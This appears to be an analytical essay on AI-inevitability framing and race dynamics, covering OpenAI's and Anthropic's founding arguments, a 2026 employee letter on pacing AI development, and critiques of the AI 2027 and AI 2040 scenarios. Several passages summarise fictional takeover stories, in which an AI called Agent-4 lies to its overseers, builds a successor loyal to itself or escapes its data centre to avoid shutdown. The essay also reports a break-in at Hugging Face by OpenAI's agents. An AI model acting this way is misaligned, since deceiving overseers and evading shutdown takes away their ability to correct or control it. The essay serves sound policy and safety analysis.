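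Money also makes companies more willing to join. Suppose the company would accept up to 5 extra percentage points of risk in return for its profits. It would then join whenever it was at least 33% sure the race would happen. Between 33% and 67%, joining makes the world more dangerous. With 8 billion people alive, 5 points of added risk means 400 million deaths on average. A company in that range also has a strong motive to persuade itself that the race is certain.

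Each company also treats the others as part of the race. If three careful companies all join because each is 80% sure that the other two will, they make their own forecast come true.

### How OpenAI's founders argued

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that closely follows the replaceability argument. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit and pay its staff like a start-up if it succeeded. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

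Fear of AI played some part in this. Both men had read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes how an AI could escape human control. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and an email that OpenAI later published includes his plan for a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

But the founders also worried about who would win. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Tom's Hardware quotes his fear that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that matches people at most mental work). He feared AI under the wrong person's control, whereas in a takeover story nobody controls the AI. Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever they had to for talent, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". According to Fortune (2024),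 OpenAI's leaders later said that he had tried to make the organisation part of Tesla, his car company, as the only hope of competing with Google.

In January 2016, someone sent Musk an essay warning that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI's founders planned to do, might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, explained the worry to the other founders. If AI suddenly began improving very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He proposed sharing less as they got closer to succeeding, but continuing to share everything for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", and neither man raised the possibility of not building AI.

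A person can also accept that AI will be built anyway and still quit working on it. When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton thought the demand made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", Fortune (2023) reported. But he quit Google that year to warn the public about AI, though he could have justified staying on the grounds that Google would carry on without him.

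### Anthropic's bet

According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it did not take the dangers seriously enough. He then co-founded Anthropic, which Lawfare quotes as calling its own existence a "calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", Anthropic argues, companies that focus on safety should be at the frontier so that less careful ones don't have it to themselves. This careful version of the argument explicitly depends on AI coming regardless.

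Fear of catastrophe had more to do with Anthropic's founding than with OpenAI's, but it did not bring Amodei into the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recounts that he was a biologist who took up AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. The risks later made him wonder whether he should work on AI at all. He rejected the fatalistic idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and decided that the risks depended on how people built it. Without that belief, he would have had no reason to start a company devoted to safety.

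Amodei says Anthropic's aim was to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. His main evidence is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to avoid losing staff or customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. But he acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger, and his recruitment anecdotes can't show which is larger.

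In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trade is worthwhile. He argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to compete on safety but also to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that job candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in. In the worked example, he would consider the 5-point benefit too generous.

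Amodei would probably not stop even if everyone else did. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. A worldwide pause that everyone observed would remove only the first reason. So his case for building AI depends less on its inevitability than Anthropic's official rationale does. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That fits the arithmetic, since a careful company that cannot reduce the risk has no safety reason to join.

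### Musk and the accelerationists

Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In July 2025, while presenting its chatbot Grok 4, he asked whether such intelligence would be good or bad for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he thought it would most likely be good. He had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to it being bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He voiced this apparent resignation while launching a product and predicting a good outcome.

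He came closer to the acceleration response in an interview with The Economist in July 2026. He said he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had then split off from it. He said that together these events had sped up AI, which he had not intended. All roads seemed to him to lead to acceleration, so he could be sad about it "or join the club". But if founding one organisation sped up the whole field, one person's choice made a large difference, which contradicts the second step of the replaceability argument.

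Musk did not act like a complete fatalist either. Fortune reported that in the same interview he urged the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to review one another's new models before release.

It is hard to say how much Musk's fear of catastrophe contributed. According to Hagy (2023), he and Altman were racing to build a safe version of AI because they both believed AI could wipe out humanity. The emails suggest that rivalry with Google was at least as important. The warnings Musk had heard for a decade may have made AI seem important enough to be worth controlling. That would be an effect of doom stories, but a different one from convincing someone that resistance is useless.

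Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are mostly enthusiasts. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found effective accelerationism under the pen name Beff Jezos, says the laws of physics favour the growth of intelligence. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, which assumes that people can slow it down. When the AI Futures Project published its recommended path, *AI 2040*, accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor. They can't have joined the race out of despair at a prediction they don't believe. The prediction may have annoyed them into arguing harder, as people do when they resent a health warning.

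### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) challenges the first step of the argument. Grace observes that people worried about extinction would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. She argues that slowing down deserves serious thought, though she doesn't claim to know that it would work.

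She argues from history that people leave most possible technologies undeveloped, including valuable ones. She thinks concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed several, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments until they had worked out rules for them.

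Human genetic modification may be her best example. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This counts against the assumption that if American researchers refuse to do something profitable, Chinese researchers will do it.

Grace also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. An AI that destroyed its owner would be worthless, so companies would build one only if they misjudged the danger or expected the harm to come later.

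Most of these technologies were easier to restrain than AI. Companies already make money from AI and armies want it, whereas few governments thought they needed human cloning to win a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, with mixed lessons. Grace notes that the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged to keep research results from helping Germany, but the United States still built the bomb. The strep A ban also shows that restraint can be a mistake. Grace based her list on her own judgement of which technologies have been slow, not on a systematic count of technologies that people tried to stop.

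Still, Grace's examples weaken the claim that AI is unstoppable, because a slowdown can be useful without being permanent. She describes a habit of treating any pressure, however small, as overwhelming, and concluding that if people can't delay AI permanently, they may as well not delay it at all. In the worked example, the rivals who slow down keep building, yet the risk falls by half.

People who fear AI also have good arguments against slowing it down. The most careful developers may be the only ones who slow down, which would leave the reckless ones ahead. Computing power could also build up during a pause, so that progress jumps when the pause ends. These arguments are about whether a slowdown would help, and someone can make them without thinking AI is inevitable.

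In a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) gives another reply to people who join the race to share in the gains. One side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but Grace argues that the AI itself may win this one, in which case coming first would be no better than coming second.

### Asking to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the text. A copy of the public list of signatories, made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.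 The total included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among the signatories were Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later. A day after publication the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

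The signatories accept part of the replaceability argument, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they treat this pressure as a problem to solve, whereas someone who uses the argument to justify joining treats it as fixed. In the worked example, the signatories are trying to lower *p*, the probability that the others will race regardless.

Their comments show that some of them were unsure they would succeed. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown and worried that the world wouldn't negotiate one in time. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to the race. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, in the United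 States and at the various companies could all see that the others wanted to slow down too. If he is right, signing such a letter does some good even before any government acts.

The statement was cautious, and signing it required little sacrifice. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that "we may never need it". Most of them presumably kept building AI after they signed. People who don't expect a slowdown can also sign in case one happens, as Danny Sawyer of Google did. He thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do harm, but he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

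The companies' leaders had changed their tone as well. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI endorsed the aim and said the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents shook Altman and led the company to pause its model training. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Altman said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. His statement is compatible with his 2015 email, because a person can think that nobody can stop AI but that people can control its speed.

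In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

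In November he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. He had called the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable" in January, but he still wanted the law to control how fast it came, which is difficult to reconcile with treating inevitability as a reason to accelerate.

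Critics question how far a company that is winning the race can be trusted to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what is profitable. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and was not worried enough to delay. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the employees around them did, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's failed auditing of the energy company Enron.

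Karpf mainly demands government enforcement, and the November plan partly meets that demand. Mowshowitz supports two of its features, leaving states free to pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm. But he complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

These events count against the idea that warnings about AI mainly push its builders to go faster, although the hacking incident and the speed of recent progress probably influenced the builders more than any scenario did. The events also don't show that anyone has slowed down for long. Someone who joined a laboratory because they thought AI was inevitable may have sped it up before they began signing letters asking to slow it down.

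### Whether the public reasons this way

Surveys of the public have mostly measured related attitudes. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, objects to the message that people must "get on board or be left in the dust", which she says makes a choice look inevitable. She found that most British adults thought they would struggle to avoid AI. This finding measures powerlessness, which she thinks is feeding resentment of technology companies rather than enthusiasm for them.

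Only 8% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly, so few people seem to want it faster for any reason. But the figure could miss people who think AI is moving too fast and join the industry anyway out of resignation. It also doesn't show why the 8% want faster development. A pollster could find out by asking them whether they would still want it if every country agreed to slow down.

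## Scenarios with several endings and scenarios that recommend a path

Some people may think nobody can slow AI down because they have read only scenarios in which nobody does. A scenario writer can end a frightening story with an appeal for action, add a second ending, describe the path governments should take, or publish several different futures. Each of these makes the bad outcome look less certain, but it reduces fatalism only if readers believe the alternative is possible and can see how people would bring it about.

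### One catastrophe and a call to act

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and humanity dies out. They end the book with an appeal to stop AI development before anything like that happens. They want governments to agree to a treaty banning work on superintelligence and to monitor the advanced chips such work would need. They point out that many people once expected a nuclear war, which the world has so far avoided. They suggest that ordinary readers can write to their representatives and join lawful protests.

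The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves readers a way to remove the danger entirely, which is for nobody to build superintelligence. The word "anyone" is more discouraging because it implies that a ban must stop every group. Suppose ten groups could build superintelligence and each has an independent 5% chance of evading a ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, and a reader who believes the title may decide that such a ban is hardly worth having. But inspections that cut each group's chance to 1% would lower the total to about 10%. Improving an imperfect ban could therefore save a great many lives, which is easy to overlook when the choice seems to be between no superintelligence anywhere and the death of everyone.

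### Two endings from one vote

The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from the same story in October 2027. By then OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on copies of an AI system called Agent-4 for its research. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to go back to an older model. But the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

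In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but *AI 2027* says, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." Agent-4 designs a more powerful successor that serves Agent-4 rather than the company, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, questions them separately, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read in plain English. Meanwhile, the president makes the trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The United States and China eventually reach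 a deal, and humans stay in control.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, based on what seemed most plausible, and this led to an ending in extinction. A hopeful ending, which had not been planned, was then added as a second branch "from roughly the same premises", based on what seemed most likely to leave humans in control.

*AI 2027* also warns readers not to treat its slowdown ending as a plan. It considers slowing down better than racing, but does "not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". It describes the ending as optimistic about how easily researchers could align AI, and as muddling through with the help of luck and of decent people winning power struggles. Readers can therefore learn from the scenario that a decision could change the outcome, but not which policies it supports.

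### Whether the better ending offers hope

AI Futures Project first described the better ending of *AI 2027* as a sort of utopia. But by July 2026, Alexander summed up the scenario's likely outcomes in Astral Codex Ten as "oligarchy or extinction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, likewise wrote that the scenario ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

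The newer descriptions fit the plot. After the slowdown, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the world, and some of them fantasise about taking over. An explanatory note in the story describes such a power grab as far from inevitable and lists ways to prevent it, such as training military AI to obey the law and letting many people monitor the most dangerous systems. Oligarchy is also much better than extinction, since the survivors might reform it. But the prospect of oligarchy is weak motivation for someone deciding whether to spend years campaigning.

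Other readers doubt that the slowdown ending could happen. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher writing in a personal capacity calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and the slowdown "an exercise in hope". The researcher expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* itself, foreseen the shutdown and escaped from its data centre as a precaution. The researcher also thinks leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would probably treat a disloyal AI as a management problem that needed better oversight. Even if both countries did pause, the researcher expects that they would cheat and that people who wanted to go faster would take the models abroad.

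One of the scenario's authors had answered a similar objection online. The author suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but bad at company politics, and that the committee could cut off its shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision, but conceded that if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the story would follow the race ending. In a later story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind it, and the plot departs from the step in which the company shuts Agent-4 down. The rivals bring the project closer to the view of the MIRI researcher, who had complained that a single clear leader was unrealistic.

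The researcher rejects the only ending in which humanity keeps control, but is not a fatalist. The same essay gives a decent chance that powerful AI is still decades away, a future *AI 2027* doesn't describe, and argues for pushing hard to bring it about. It also discusses the worry that a document like *AI 2027* could be self-fulfilling. The researcher thinks it is very important not to assume that countries must race or that people are helpless, but also thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and the race seems more realistic to the researcher than the slowdown.

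Sergey, in *LessDoom*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that readers would take the better ending too seriously. He argued that if one ending brings abundance and the other kills everyone, most people will ignore the disclaimers and see an endorsement of the first. The authors do favor the vote to slow down, so these readers' main mistake would be to think the authors also endorse what happens after it.

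Sergey also objected that AI 2027 ignores the main risk of slowing down, which is that a Chinese laboratory might win. That is overstated, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and by December 2027 DeepCent's AI is about as capable. OpenBrain can still compete because the president has given it five times as much computing power. But Sergey is right that neither ending shows China winning. People who fear that outcome more than they fear AI may conclude that AI 2027 avoids the hard case, and continue to think that racing is the only choice.

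A commenter under Sergey's post replied that when one side in a race slows down, the other can slow down too, and that China's leaders may not want to race. The commenter added that an AI nobody controls would kill everyone whichever country built it, so a Chinese victory matters only if the AI obeys its makers. The last argument is strong if one accepts *AI 2027*'s premise that Agent-4 obeys nobody. The others are guesses about how the Chinese government would behave, and a third ending would have been a good place to examine them.

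### What the committee leaves for everyone else

The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so only two people have to change their minds for humanity to survive. This makes the disaster look easy to avoid, but hardly any readers will ever sit on such a committee.

The public does have some influence in the story. In the slowdown ending, immense public pressure partly explains the committee's vote. Congress has demanded documents and testimony, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. But this happens before the story splits, so the public is just as angry in the race ending, where the committee ignores that anger. Readers can't tell whether more pressure would have changed the vote there.

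AI Futures Project's main answer is a separately published page of advice. It begins with an imagined world that is ready for an intelligence explosion, which gives readers more to aim for than the better ending of *AI 2027* does. In this world, companies publish detailed arguments for why their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and hold back if outsiders find the arguments weak. They log every request that executives or the president make to the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to seize power. The United States and China use inspectors and monitoring devices on chips to check that both are keeping their agreement.

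The page suggests donating, talking with friends, joining public debate and doing several kinds of work, including testing AI systems, journalism, information security and running the offices of safety organisations. It mentions that a high-school student founded Encode, a group that campaigns on AI. It also tells readers not to do anything that seems very bad by ordinary ethical standards, however urgent the danger.

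The page has useful information about what people can do, but little about how much it would help. Health researchers found that frightening messages worked better when people were also told that the remedy was effective, and readers can't learn from this page whether a donation or a conversation would make a slowdown noticeably more likely. The advice is also on a different website from the story, so many people must have finished the race ending without seeing it.

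The scenario could have connected the two. The turning point in its plot is a leaked memo, without which there would have been no public outcry and perhaps no committee. Laws that protect whistleblowers would make such a leak more likely, and voters can ask legislators to pass them. A sentence saying so beside the leak would show ordinary readers something they could do.

### A path the authors recommend

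When *AI 2027* came out, a reader asked for another good ending, made up of actions its authors did recommend. One of them replied that they had tried to write it but had struggled to make it feel realistic. In that ending, the leading American and Chinese projects would both stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment, and the two countries would pause smarter-than-human AI for one to twenty years, or perhaps longer. Another reader urged them to keep trying, saying that many people had become hopeless and fatalistic because the world seemed to be in such a dire state.

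In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much longer attempt, Plan A. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

Alexander explains that the authors let America make only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to cheat. The plan has to work even if neither side trusts the other. It runs roughly as follows:

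1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They use sales records and the enormous power consumption of data centres to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts.
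5. They use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to align more powerful ones.

Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles behind the plan. Governments should buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely so that no company or country has a monopoly, and keep the progress reversible. Reversibility is needed because the world would go on making chips during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The countries would therefore agree in advance to destroy the newer data centres.

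Much of this is evidence, absent from *AI 2027*, that a slowdown could work. The authors estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. A sceptic can dispute these figures, but they make it harder to claim that nobody has any idea how to enforce a treaty.

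Alexander also argues that accelerationists would get more from slowing down under Plan A than they now expect from going fast, including a cure for cancer by 2035. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and governments share out the gains. But by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and Kokotajlo admits that life could be "bewildering and scary". Some readers may find this recommended future frightening, and it would be odd to call them fatalists for not campaigning for it.

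The plan puts the chance that governments will try something like it at 5 to 20%. If they do, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Overall, he expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

Suppose the chance of Plan A is 10% and the risk of catastrophe without it is 60%. The 60% is invented, but Kokotajlo does think that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. Then:

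overall risk = 10% × 15% + 90% × 60% = 55.5%

If campaigners raise the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11%, the overall risk falls by 0.45 percentage points to 55.05%, which would save 36 million lives on average. So someone who believes the plan will probably never happen still has a strong reason to support it.

Kokotajlo and Alexander have also given reasons for publishing a plan that will probably fail. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that may not listen. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plan ready then shapes what follows. If so, Plan A could become much more likely after a serious accident.

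Axios reported the authors as saying that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. That is a mixed message for anyone worried about inevitability framing, because it treats the technology's arrival as settled. The claim that people can't prevent superintelligence is also stronger than the plan requires, since the pause can continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox, if nobody works out how to make superintelligence safe.

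A reader of the announcement praised its detail but doubted the politics. The reader took the scenario to assume that by 2028 American leaders would see AI much as safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that has to be settled with China. In the reader's view, a government that frightened would be more likely to take over the AI companies, an option missing from the scenario. This is a serious objection to the plan as a forecast, but a recommendation only needs to be possible. Still, a plan that depends on unusually wise leaders can leave readers waiting for them to appear.

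In Plan A, an American president makes the most important decision in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's suggestions for listeners are mostly for specialists. Engineers could build devices that verify what a data centre is doing, and policy experts could work on smaller measures, such as making companies reserve 80% of their computing power for customers and use only 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which at least gives American voters something to demand without waiting for China. Alexander suggests a modest task for everyone else, which is to ask where a politician's proposal to ban data centres or scrap safety rules would lead, and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A.

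### Sets of scenarios

Some organisations publish many scenarios without recommending any. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them mainly by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Policymakers are meant to check a proposed law against all of the scenarios and choose measures that would work in most.

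Having ten endings keeps any single outcome from looking inevitable, but an ending can be uncertain without depending on what anyone does. In the scenario "Plateau", AI progress stalls and a company makes one last enormous attempt to train a better system. In the first ending, the attempt disappoints, investment collapses, and people get used to AI that is useful but limited. In the second, it succeeds, and the new methods spread until criminals are using freely available AI to attack businesses and local governments. Which ending occurs depends on whether a training method works, and no voter or legislator can affect that.

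People do make choices later in the second ending. A company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, and governments decline to restrict such models because public services depend on them. Hackers then remove the safeguards. A reader could draw lessons from this about when to restrict open models and about strengthening computer security in advance. Better security would also help in the first ending, where cybercrime rises too but large organisations have good defences. CFG wants policymakers to find measures like this, although a reader has to compare the endings to see this one.

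The AI Pathways project, from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, describes two futures without a catastrophe. Its authors thought people often mentioned these futures but rarely pictured them in detail. In one, researchers build powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own, and get many of the benefits of human-level AI without creating it. In the other, called d/acc, many groups develop AI in a decentralised and democratic way and prioritise technologies that defend people. The project gives a timeline for each future, the conditions it depends on, and its disadvantages.

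These are stories about what people could choose to build, so they avoid the problem with "Plateau". The institute worked with the forecasting website Metaculus on questions about milestones in each future, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. This gave readers something to do straight away, though discussing a forecast gives them little influence over what a laboratory builds. Someone who doesn't already fear AI may also see no reason to prefer these paths to a faster one.

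The designs differ most in who would have to act:

| Scenario | What would change the outcome | Who would have to do it | What an ordinary reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A worldwide ban | Governments | Write to representatives, protest |
| *AI 2027* | A vote to slow down, then research and luck | A committee of ten | Follow the separate advice |
| *AI 2040* | A verified deal between the United States and China | Both countries' leaders | Demand smaller laws, question politicians |
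| CFG's five scenarios | Policy in some cases, technical luck in others | Mostly governments and companies | Little, since they are meant for policymakers |
| AI Pathways | Building different kinds of AI | Researchers, companies and governments | Discuss and forecast the milestones |

### Experiments on endings and choice

No experiment has compared these designs using AI scenarios, but climate researchers have tested something similar. Troy et al. randomly assigned 382 American adults to read one of four short blog posts, which described a dark climate future in 2040, a bright one, both futures, or, for comparison, handwashing. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7, adjusted for political views.

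| Blog post | Intention to act | Fear | Hope | Arguing against the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Bright future | 3.78 | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 |
| Both futures | 3.68 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 |
| Handwashing | 3.65 | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 |

The differences in people's intentions were small enough to be due to chance. Intentions were strongest among people who read only the dark future, which doesn't fit the assumption that a purely bad ending makes people give up. People who read both futures were about as frightened as those who read only the dark one, and no more hopeful than the handwashing group. They also argued with the post more than the handwashing group did, though advice about washing your hands is hard to dispute.

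Everyone who read about both futures read the dark future first, and their post was twice as long as the others, so a different arrangement might have worked better. The researchers also suggest that readers may have found the combination confusing because it didn't say which future was more likely. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes the branch in which everybody dies as the more plausible one.

Compared with the post about handwashing, the post about a bright future raised hope only in people who already had above-average confidence in what society could achieve together. People with little such confidence argued more with all three climate posts. If AI scenarios work the same way, a hopeful ending may give the least hope to fatalists, who especially need it. The letters from 2050 that Powdthavee and colleagues tested also described both futures, and they seem to have made the good one less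 believable too.

Three American experiments from 2020 came closer to testing inevitability by changing how a climate message ended. In the first, 200 people read a text with an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video whose last six seconds differed, then read a matching text. Those who got the pessimistic ending rated the risk of climate change about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7, although the difference in the first experiment was borderline and could have been due to chance.

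In the third experiment, 1,115 people got an optimistic ending, a pessimistic one that left some hope, or a fatalistic one suggesting that it was too late to turn things around. They then rated how strongly they believed that their own actions influenced climate change. The pessimistic endings stirred more emotion, and people who felt more emotion held this belief more strongly, so the researchers concluded that pessimistic endings strengthen it. That conclusion goes too far, because the average ratings were almost the same in all three groups and no higher in the groups with gloomier endings.

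The result is still useful because the study directly tested a fatalistic ending and found that it did not make people feel more powerless. But the test was weak, because people rated the fatalistic ending as only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one, so many may have missed the message that it was too late. The question was also about their own influence, and someone can believe that driving less affects the climate a little and still think that nobody can prevent a disaster. The study did not measure what people did afterwards.

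Another possible remedy is to let readers choose the ending, since people who control a story might feel more able to act outside it. Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, using an online story about alcohol. Dutch university students read a warning about organ failure and then imagined themselves at a house party. One group decided whether to accept a drink, with up to four chances to refuse. The other group read matching versions without making decisions. Refusing led to a safe journey home, and the story showed how drinking could have ended in death.

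The researchers analysed data from 123 of the 178 students. Those who had made the decisions felt more control over the story (4.9 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale). But they were no more confident that they could limit their drinking, and no more likely to intend to.

The experiment had several weaknesses. The researchers ran the two groups one after the other and did not assign students to them at random. Students' confidence averaged about 6 out of 7 at the start, so it could hardly have risen. With only about 60 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

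Even a better result would be weak evidence for the value of the choice at the end of *AI 2027*. Students reading the alcohol story practised refusing a drink, which they could soon do in real life, whereas readers of *AI 2027* click on an ending to find out what a committee decides. They would come closer to practising an action of their own if they had to choose what a senator's constituent, a journalist or an engineer at OpenBrain did next, and could see whether it changed the committee's vote. Nobody appears to have tested a story like that.

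### Rewriting a bad ending

A writer who expects disaster can make its causes clearer without inventing a happy ending. Here is an invented passage of the kind critics object to:

> The engineers' warnings changed nothing, and in June the company trained the new system anyway. By the time Washington understood, copies were running in thirty countries and nobody could turn them off. It was always going to end this way, and by Christmas there was no one left.

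Suppose the writer puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. The fourth sentence contradicts that estimate, because an outcome with a 40% chance of not happening had not "always been going to" happen. The writer could replace it with an account of what went wrong:

> In June the company trained the new system anyway. Federal inspectors could have halted the work if a bill giving them that power had not failed by one vote in a Senate committee in March. Two senators had been undecided until the final week, and few of their constituents had called. Inspectors would have had about an even chance of preventing what followed. Without them, the engineers' warnings changed nothing. By the time the government understood, copies were running in thirty countries and nobody could turn them off, and by Christmas no one was left alive.

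Everyone still dies, but a reader can now see that senators could have passed an inspection law, and that the law would have had about an even chance of preventing the deaths. Ordinary people also have a part in the story, since anyone in the undecided senators' two states could have called them.

The writer should check that these details fit the overall estimate. Suppose such a bill has a 20% chance of passing in the real world and would halve the risk. For the overall risk to be 60%, it must be about 67% without the law and 33% with it:

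20% × 33.3% + 80% × 66.7% = 60%

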